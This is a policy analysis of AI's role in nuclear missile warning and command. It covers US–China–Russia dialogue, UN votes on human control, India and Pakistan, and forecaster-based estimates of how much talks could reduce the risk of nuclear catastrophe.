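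The end of New START makes AI somewhat more dangerous, even though the treaty did not cover software. Without official data, the United States and Russia each have to rely more on satellite images and intercepted signals to judge what the other is doing, and they increasingly use AI to sort this material. Each can also put more warheads on its existing missiles, which would give the other more reason to fear a first strike. The treaty's consultative commission, in which American and Russian specialists were supposed to meet at least twice a year, would have been a natural place to ask how each country uses AI in missile warning.

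The United States and Russia still have their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents and a 1988 agreement that requires them to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles. China and Russia signed their own launch-notice agreement in 2009 and extended it in 2020. The United States and China have no published equivalent, although China has sometimes given notice voluntarily. A three-way agreement would only have to fill that gap, so it is a sensible first subject for the dialogue. It would also help warning officers and their software, since an announced launch is much less likely to look like an attack.

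### Why a US–China crisis involves Russia

A US–China agreement on AI in missile warning would not cover Russia's warheads on high alert. The shortest route from American missile silos to most of China crosses Russia, so if the United States fired those missiles at China, Russian officers would see them coming and have to decide within minutes whether Russia was the target. The United States could avoid this by firing from submarines in the Pacific, but Russia could not be sure that it would. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not reach the Russian officers, and the US–Russian hotline would help only if someone in Washington thought to use it and Moscow believed the message.

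Russia may also have influenced how China detects an attack. In October 2019 Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system. How much help it gave is unknown. If Chinese engineers adopted Russian methods for telling a missile from a false signal, the two systems could make some of the same mistakes, and Moscow might confirm a false alarm when a Chinese officer asked it to check.

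### Russia's semi-automatic system

Russia has made no pledge on human control like the one Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima. Its nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised three days after the Lima meeting, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but does not address how much of the surrounding work a machine may do. The doctrine also lists reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across Russia's border among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. Software that miscounted drones or misjudged where they were heading could therefore affect a nuclear decision.

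Russia's position is harder to interpret because of Perimeter, a partly automatic system it inherited from the Soviet Union. Perimeter entered service in 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still operational. According to former Soviet officers, once the leadership has activated the system, sensors look for the light, shaking, radiation and pressure of nuclear explosions on Russian territory. If they detect any and the system has lost contact with the military headquarters, the officers in its bunker can fire rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving forces.

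Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, argued that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could activate it and wait, knowing that Russia would retaliate even if the warning was true and he died. This is a good argument, since Perimeter would remove the main reason to launch on warning. But it depends on the bunker officers, who would be cut off from everyone else and know little beyond the sensor readings, so they would be badly placed to discover a mistake. If Russia replaced them with software, or used AI to make the sensor readings look more conclusive, the system would lose most of its protection against error.

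Russia could probably sign a statement on human control without changing Perimeter, nicknamed the "dead hand", because by most accounts a person still sends the order. The statement would be more useful if Russia publicly confirmed this, but at present Russia gains something from leaving it unclear. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "dead hand" during a quarrel with Trump on social media. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia.

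### The five recognised powers and the treaty review

Officials from the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) have met since 2009 to discuss risk and doctrine. The meetings have produced little apart from joint statements and a glossary of nuclear terms, and no published agreement on AI. According to Davenport, an American official who described Washington's proposals to the group in April 2026 did not list AI among the subjects, though it could fit under risk reduction.

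The group is closer to agreement on human control than its record suggests. Britain, France and the United States made a joint commitment in 2022, and China accepted the Lima pledge in 2024. A five-power statement would therefore need only one new commitment, from Russia, though the Trump administration would also have to be willing to repeat its predecessor's promise. The statement could be as short as the 2022 sentence on nuclear war. The war in Ukraine is the obvious obstacle, since Britain and France have little wish to help Putin look responsible, but the five powers have kept meeting through most of the war.

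The NPT's wider membership could have encouraged the five nuclear-weapon states. Almost every country belongs to the treaty, and its members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 for a review conference. They failed to reach a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), as they had in 2015 and 2022. Any member can block the final document, so a dispute over one issue can block everything else in it, including any paragraph on AI. The conference is a good place for countries without nuclear weapons to put pressure on the five, but not for settling technical rules.

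### The votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has gone furthest. On 1 December 2025 it adopted a non-binding resolution, proposed by Mexico, on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), calls for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. This is much broader than the Lima pledge, which covers only the decision to use the weapons.

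The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. On the same day, the Assembly voted on a broader text about military AI. That text followed one that the Assembly's disarmament committee had approved in 2024, as the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* describes.

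| | Military AI, 2024 (committee vote) | Military AI, 2025 | AI in nuclear command and control, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, against, abstaining | 165, 2, 6 | 167, 5, 5 | 118, 9, 44 |
| United States | For | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Neither opposed nor abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Did not oppose |
| Britain and France | Neither opposed nor abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |

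The United States switched to opposing the broader text after Trump returned to office. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare considers the American vote on the nuclear text consistent with that outlook. That outlook probably isn't the whole explanation, because Britain and France also voted against the nuclear text without supporting a campaign against global governance.

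All three Western powers had promised human control in 2022, so they were presumably objecting to this text rather than to the principle. The text ties human control to the elimination of nuclear weapons and covers whole systems that they keep secret. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate, speaking about the nuclear votes, blamed China and Russia for avoiding meaningful arms control and said that a shortage of conferences and joint statements was not the obstacle to disarmament.

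Russia has long argued that existing international law covers military AI and that talks on it belong in a Geneva group on autonomous weapons. That reasoning would lead Russia to vote against both texts, and Perimeter gives it another reason to oppose the nuclear one.

China did not vote against the nuclear text, but it probably did not vote for it either. Egypt's delegate complained that the nuclear-weapon states had "elected to turn their back" despite Mexico's efforts to find common ground. An abstention would fit China's position in Lima, where it accepted human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons but not of the systems around that decision. China has not made its reasons public.

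Some countries that wanted the resolution to succeed also criticized it. Switzerland voted for it but told the committee that the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular, or describe the follow-up work in enough detail. It also thought the text could have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt regretted how much Mexico had already given up to win support. Mexico's experience suggests that weakening a text does not necessarily win the support of nuclear-armed states.

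No vote on a successor to the nuclear text had been widely reported by early December 2026. In November a UN General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, but the resolution explicitly excludes military uses, according to CNews, a Russian technology news site. Later that month governments in Geneva agreed to keep discussing rules for autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other arms producers weakened the outcome and left open whether any rules would be binding.

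On 4 December the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had still influenced them, and pointed to a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear-test veterans and a more generous French compensation law. The conference may have had some influence, but compensating people for past tests is far easier than changing how a missile-warning centre works.

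A few days earlier, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto had warned the campaign's forum that fast AI could leave less time for deliberation and that biased or false information could enter military responses, but he acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

### Summits on military AI

Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. The hosts did not invite Russia. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about the same number endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The United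 States and China did not sign.

The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in The Hague. An early version included the broad wording on human control from the 2022 US nuclear policy, but the version that countries endorsed in November 2023 left this out. Nearly 60 countries had joined by late 2024, mostly American allies and partners, but China, Russia, India and Pakistan had not. The summits and the declaration may improve how ordinary armies test their AI, but they have lost the United States and China, the two countries whose conduct matters most over Taiwan, and they do little about nuclear weapons.

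### Two, three, five or all

Talks among more states cover more of the danger, but agreement is harder to reach. The third column of this table uses estimates from 2025. The last column uses the illustrative assumption that each government has an independent 70% chance of accepting a given text.

| Participants | Pairs of states that must trust each other | Share of the world's warheads | Chance that all accept |
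|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 1 | About half | 49% |
| With Russia | 3 | Over 90% | 34% |
| The five recognised powers | 10 | About 96% | 17% |
| All nine nuclear-armed states | 36 | All | 4% |

Real governments do not decide independently of one another. Russia might refuse a text that China and the United States had written without it, or accept one partly because China had. But the table still shows that, counting only warheads, Russia would add a lot and Britain and France would add little.

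Secrets are easier to keep in a smaller group. American engineers might tell their Chinese counterparts how to test a warning system for shared errors, but they would be more careful with Russian officers in the room. Excluding Russia protects less than it seems to, however, because what Beijing learns may reach Moscow anyway. Two countries can also exchange messages faster than a larger group. An officer who wants to know within ten minutes whether an AI agent is Chinese should not have to wait for five governments to clear a message.

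Larger groups have more legitimacy, which matters most for a simple rule that every nuclear-armed state could follow. Countries without nuclear weapons would also suffer from a nuclear war, and they can reasonably object to rules written only by the states likely to fight one. Still, the 118 votes in the Assembly gave American and Russian planners little reason to change their systems, while the Lima pledge had only two supporters but both had nuclear weapons.

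The measures don't all have to go through the same forum. Washington and Beijing could keep the AI incident channel and any discussion of testing to themselves. The five powers are a better forum for the human-control pledge, which reveals no secrets and would lose nothing if more states joined. The three-way dialogue suits launch notices and warnings about attacks that cross another country's territory. Washington or Beijing might use Russia's absence as an excuse to delay what they could do now. There is no reason to delay a hotline until Moscow joins, though waiting would make sense for limits on warheads, since neither the United States nor China will accept them while ignoring Russia.

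### India and Pakistan

Even an agreement among all five powers would leave out India and Pakistan. Each has fewer than 200 warheads. A missile can fly between them in a few minutes, so they would have less time to catch a mistake than the United States or China would in most attacks. They fought for four days in May 2025 with missiles and large numbers of drones, and stopped after their senior operations officers spoke by telephone.

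India's position is compatible with the Lima pledge. In October 2026 its representative told the UN that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India also said it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal agreement and repeated its long-standing call for states to take nuclear weapons off high alert. Pakistan rejects no first use because it relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's larger army.

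A US–China hotline could not have helped India and Pakistan in March 2022, when an Indian crew accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile during maintenance. The missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed. Pakistan complained that India had not used the two countries' military hotline to warn it, and India did not publicly admit the mistake for two days. A 2005 agreement between them required notice of missile tests but covered only ballistic missiles. A 2007 agreement required immediate notice of nuclear accidents, but this missile carried no nuclear warhead.

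Pakistan did not retaliate, perhaps because it was peacetime and only one missile had arrived. The two governments could extend the 2007 agreement to any missile or drone that crosses the border by accident, including one that software launched or misdirected. They could do this without US or Chinese permission, though a working US–China channel might give them a model. India also plans its nuclear forces partly against China, so it is likely to judge any such model by whether Beijing answers.

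## How much could dialogue reduce the risk

Talks between the United States and China would probably lower the risk of nuclear war slightly. Even a small reduction could be valuable because a nuclear war would kill so many people. Nobody can measure the reduction directly, but surveys of forecasters and a few assumptions give a rough estimate.

### How likely forecasters think a nuclear catastrophe is

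The best survey dates from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network asked 110 specialists in nuclear weapons policy and 41 "superforecasters" (people who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier tournaments) how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years.

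The median expert said 5%, and the middle half of the experts gave answers from 1% to 18.5%. The median superforecaster said 1%, and the middle half gave answers from 0.15% to 2.3%. A separate sample of 401 members of the public had a median of 10%.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses a similar gap in forecasts of other disasters and argues that the experts are more likely to be wrong than the superforecasters. People who worry too much about catastrophes may be drawn to studying them, while superforecasters who are too optimistic find out when their predictions fail. This is plausible, but superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions settled within months, and someone who always predicted that rare disasters would not happen would have an excellent record until one did.

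The experts were also a poor sample of people who know China. Only one of the 110 was born there, and only 12 chose the United States and China as their area for the survey. The median estimate among those 12 was a 15% chance that a US–China conflict would be the main cause of a catastrophe if one occurred, compared with 10% among the other experts.

Their answers about Taiwan imply a larger share. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade by 2030, and thought an invasion would make a catastrophe by 2045 about 2.3 times as likely. If the overall risk is 5%, it would be 11.5% with an invasion and about 2.8% without one, so the extra danger from an invasion would account for about 43% of the total. The same calculation with the superforecasters' medians gives about 21%. Some of that danger would come from other countries, and combining medians from different questions gives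 only a rough estimate, but a US–China share of a quarter is reasonable.

More recent surveys are less useful because they count how many people expect a war, which is weak evidence of how probable one is. In late 2025 the Atlantic Council questioned 447 people who were interested in world affairs and had chosen to take part. Of these, 41% expected another world war by 2036, according to interez.sk's *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036. Ich názor vás nepoteší*. Taiwan was the place they named most often. But nearly 79% expected nobody to use nuclear weapons in a conflict during that time. In a Politico poll of February 2026, 46% of Americans thought a world war within five years was quite likely. A columnist in Cyprus Mail's *How realistic are the fears of World War III?* (2026) calls the real probability "very, very small".

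### What they think policies would achieve

Williams and colleagues also asked how much six policies would change the risk of a catastrophe anywhere in the world. They told participants to count only a policy's own effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between countries.

| Policy | Cut in risk, median expert | Cut in risk, median superforecaster | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
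|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command and control | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Ratifying the nuclear test ban | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Ending production of material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
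| All six | 50% | 42% | Not asked | Not asked |

The crisis communications network ranked first in both groups, but it is much more ambitious than the AI incident channel. All nine nuclear-armed states would take part, their leaders could speak directly, and the equipment would keep working if other systems failed. Skeptical respondents pointed out that some governments had not used the hotlines they already had. This has been true of Beijing.

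In a failsafe review, a government looks for ways its own systems could cause an accidental or mistaken launch. It does not need a rival's agreement to do this, so Washington and Beijing could each start a review now.

Under the AI measure, the five recognised nuclear powers would agree on how to judge the dangers and suspend the riskiest uses. This goes well beyond what the United States and China have discussed in public.

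Ten experts also considered a regular US–China nuclear dialogue. Their median estimate was a 25% cut in the risk of catastrophe, and they gave the dialogue a 45% chance of happening. The 25% figure is hard to accept if conflict between the two countries causes only 15% of the world's risk, because even abolishing that conflict would then cut the total by only 15%. The experts may have been thinking only of the risk between the United States and China, or they may have expected better relations to calm other disputes. They were judging annual or twice-yearly meetings of senior defence, foreign-affairs and energy officials, with military officers present. The AI Dialogue, which the US Treasury leads, does not yet resemble this.

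The median expert and superforecaster in the survey would not have changed their forecasts after a statement by every openly nuclear-armed state that humans would control launches, or after a US–China summit. This was true even though these questions, unlike those about the six policies, let participants count a statement or summit as a sign of better relations. The result suggests that most participants would expect little from the human-control pledge, which only two states have made.

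These judgements are better than guesses, since the typical participant spent nine hours on the surveys. But a third of the participants gave at least one answer that Williams and colleagues discarded because it contradicted another answer or the participant's written reasoning. Experts with longer careers tended to expect less from the policies.

### How much of the danger involves AI or a mistake

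There appears to be no published estimate of the share of nuclear risk that comes from AI. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that existing systems could magnify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. All of this is plausible, but it does not show how large the share is. According to *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026), a Lancet commission of 37 experts put nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top of a list of 17 threats to health up to 2100, but treated them as separate threats.

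In the 2024 survey, the median expert thought that suspending the riskiest uses of AI would cut the risk of nuclear war by 20%, which implies that those uses cause at least 20% of it. The superforecasters' answer implies at least 7%. Some participants may have credited the cooperation itself with part of the benefit, in which case the true shares would be smaller.

Mistakes can cause a war even when AI isn't involved, and talks might prevent some of them. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance that by 2030 a state would use a nuclear weapon because it wrongly believed it was under attack, and a 1% chance that one would do so deliberately and with accurate information, so mistakes make up a little over half of the two combined. For superforecasters the figures were 0.1% and 0.5%, so mistakes make up about a sixth. An earlier group of professional forecasters, in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*,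 put the chance of full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35% and considered an accident or false alarm the most likely route to nuclear escalation.

### An illustrative calculation

The following calculation multiplies four numbers. They are assumptions chosen to show the method, though the survey gives some support for each.

- The chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 is 5%.
- A quarter of that risk arises between the United States and China.
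- AI or a misreading of the other side matters in 30% of the US–China cases.
- Talks would prevent 20% of the cases in which AI or misreading matters.

0.05 × 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.00075

The worldwide risk of nuclear war falls by 0.075 percentage points, from 5% to 4.925%. This reduction is 1.5% of the worldwide risk, or 6% of the risk of nuclear war between the US and China.

The 20% estimate assumes that the talks go well, so that the two governments have a channel they both answer and their nuclear officials have compared ways of testing warning software. The median expert expected 25% from a crisis network and the median superforecaster 15%, so 20% is a fair guess if the talks succeed. It would be far too high for the arrangements in place in December 2026. If those prevented only 2% of the relevant cases, the risk would fall by 0.0075 points.

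The estimate is the product of four numbers, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The most uncertain numbers therefore add the most uncertainty to the estimate. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other three fixed.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Reduction with low value (points) | Reduction with high value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk by 2045 | 1% | 18.5% | 0.015 | 0.28 |
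| Share between the United States and China | 10% | 40% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Share involving AI or misreading | 15% | 55% | 0.038 | 0.14 |
| Share that talks prevent | 2% | 40% | 0.0075 | 0.15 |

The estimate depends most on the total risk and the share of it that talks would prevent. The share matters more because it could be zero, or even negative if an agreement made planners feel safer than they were. It is also the number the two governments can most influence, by deciding what to discuss and whom to send.

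The reduction ranges from 0.0003 points with all four low values to 1.6 points with all four high values, which is more than 5,000 times as much. The 0.075 figure is only one value in that range.

If a catastrophe killed 10 million people, the minimum under the definition, a reduction of 0.075 percentage points would avoid 7,500 deaths on average. The figure would be 75,000 if it killed 100 million, and 750,000 if it killed a billion, as a war that caused a worldwide famine might. These averages leave out smaller nuclear wars, such as a few explosions at sea near Taiwan, so they miss some of the benefit.

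The figure of 7,500 lives saved is an average. The talks would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of preventing a war that would kill at least 10 million people, and would otherwise prevent no catastrophe.

### Why nobody can check the estimate

The United States and China have both had nuclear weapons since 1964 and have never used them against each other. That record rules out only very high estimates of the risk. Even if the risk had been 3% every year, the two countries would have had about a 15% chance of getting through those 62 years without a nuclear war. The experts' estimate of 5% by 2045 is only about 0.25% a year for the whole world. A statistician would need a history containing thousands of nuclear wars to detect a 6% fall in the US–China part of that risk.

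The lack of wars also makes it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists predictions from the autumn of 2022 about whether Russia would explode a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. The forecasting group Samotsvety said 16% and the company Good Judgment said 5%. Russia did not, which only slightly favours the lower estimate. Someone who had trusted the two equally should afterwards have been about 53% confident that Good Judgment had the better figure.

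Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) show in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* how widely informed people's estimates can differ. In 2024 they held three workshops, one of them on the United States and China, each with 12 to 14 forecasters and specialists. Participants read about imaginary crises in 2029 that had already killed 25 people, and estimated the chance of each further step towards all-out nuclear war. For one of the China crises, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance of all-out war differed by a factor of 100 billion billion (20 orders of magnitude). If that crisis happened once a second, all-out war would come after about 11 seconds by one participant's estimates, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

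Some of that gap is meaningless, since nobody can distinguish a chance of one in a trillion from one much smaller. But the differences remained enormous when Kwong and colleagues excluded the most extreme answers. Specialist knowledge made no visible difference to the estimates.

It would also be hard to separate the effect of talks from the state of relations. Governments tend to meet when relations are improving, and China has often cut contacts when they worsened, so talks will tend to coincide with quiet years even if they do nothing. A frightening crisis may also persuade leaders to start talking, as the Cuban missile crisis did when it led to the first US–Soviet hotline, and this could make talks seem to be associated with danger.

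Near misses are hard to use as a substitute for wars, even though there have been more of them, because governments keep many secret and historians disagree about which ones count. Williams and colleagues compare six lists. One has 24 incidents between 1956 and 2016, or about one every two and a half years. Another has three cases between 1945 and 2017 in which a government very seriously considered using nuclear weapons, or one every 24 years. A working hotline might even seem to increase the risk, because each side would learn about incidents that the other had previously hidden.

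AI adds to the secrecy. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, September 2022) forecast whether each country would build a neural network into an essential part of its nuclear command and control by 2028, and whether the public would know by 2038. The median answers were 20% for the United States and 15% for China. One forecaster thought it 70% likely that China would do it, but gave only a 15% chance that anyone outside would find out. If that forecaster is right, researchers could not tell when the danger began, let alone whether talks had reduced it.

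### Whether such figures are worth using

Taken literally, the calculation makes talks look like extremely good value. If meetings, staff and a secure channel cost $10 million a year for 20 years, or $200 million in total, avoiding 7,500 deaths would cost about $27,000 per death. US government agencies commonly treat safety rules as worthwhile even at more than $10 million per death avoided. With all four low values, talks would avoid about 30 deaths, at a cost of under $7 million each.

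The survey's own answers give a similar impression. The median expert thought a $500 million non-profit campaign would raise the chance of a crisis communications network from 15% to 25%. If the total risk were 5% and the network cut it by a quarter, the campaign would cost about $40,000 per death avoided. With the superforecasters' medians, it would cost a little over $400,000.

Williams and colleagues advise against using their results in this way. Much of the value of preventing nuclear war may come from avoiding wars far worse than the one they asked about, and a policy that helps prevent a smaller war might not help prevent a larger one.

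A more practical objection to the US–China talks is that concessions matter more than the money spent. In the central case, the talks remove 6% of the nuclear risk between the two countries. A concession on Taiwan that made a nuclear war with China 6% more likely would cancel that benefit, and nobody can estimate the effect of a concession so precisely. The $27,000 figure therefore supports the talks only if they require nothing beyond money and time.

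Critics can also say that a number such as 0.075 looks more scientific than it is, and that officials who see it will forget how it was made. The workshops partly support this worry. Participants stressed in discussion how uncertain escalation was, yet their numbers implied, on average, a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would follow one particular sequence of steps, and they did not agree on which one.

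Leaving out the numbers is also dangerous, because officials judge the odds anyway. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, American military chiefs put the chance of success at 30% but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. In 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence saw a 50% chance that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Kwong and colleagues say this estimate influenced American policy. They recommend giving leaders forecasts with the uncertainty clearly stated, which seems better than leaving the numbers out or taking them at face value.

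Rough numbers are most useful for comparing measures. Estimates from the workshop participants implied a 40–45% chance that fewer than 100 people had died in a crisis by the time an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert. Kwong and colleagues conclude that preventing early alerts deserves more attention. A message or a familiar contact on the other side might prevent such an alert. Stopping a nuclear war from growing after the first explosion would in theory help even more, but participants often struggled to name a practical way to do it.

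Comparing options also doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, the most disputed number, because it affects every option equally. If bringing nuclear officials into the AI Dialogue raised the share of cases the Dialogue prevents from 2% to 20%, the talks would do ten times as much good, whether the chance of catastrophe by 2045 is 1% or 5%.
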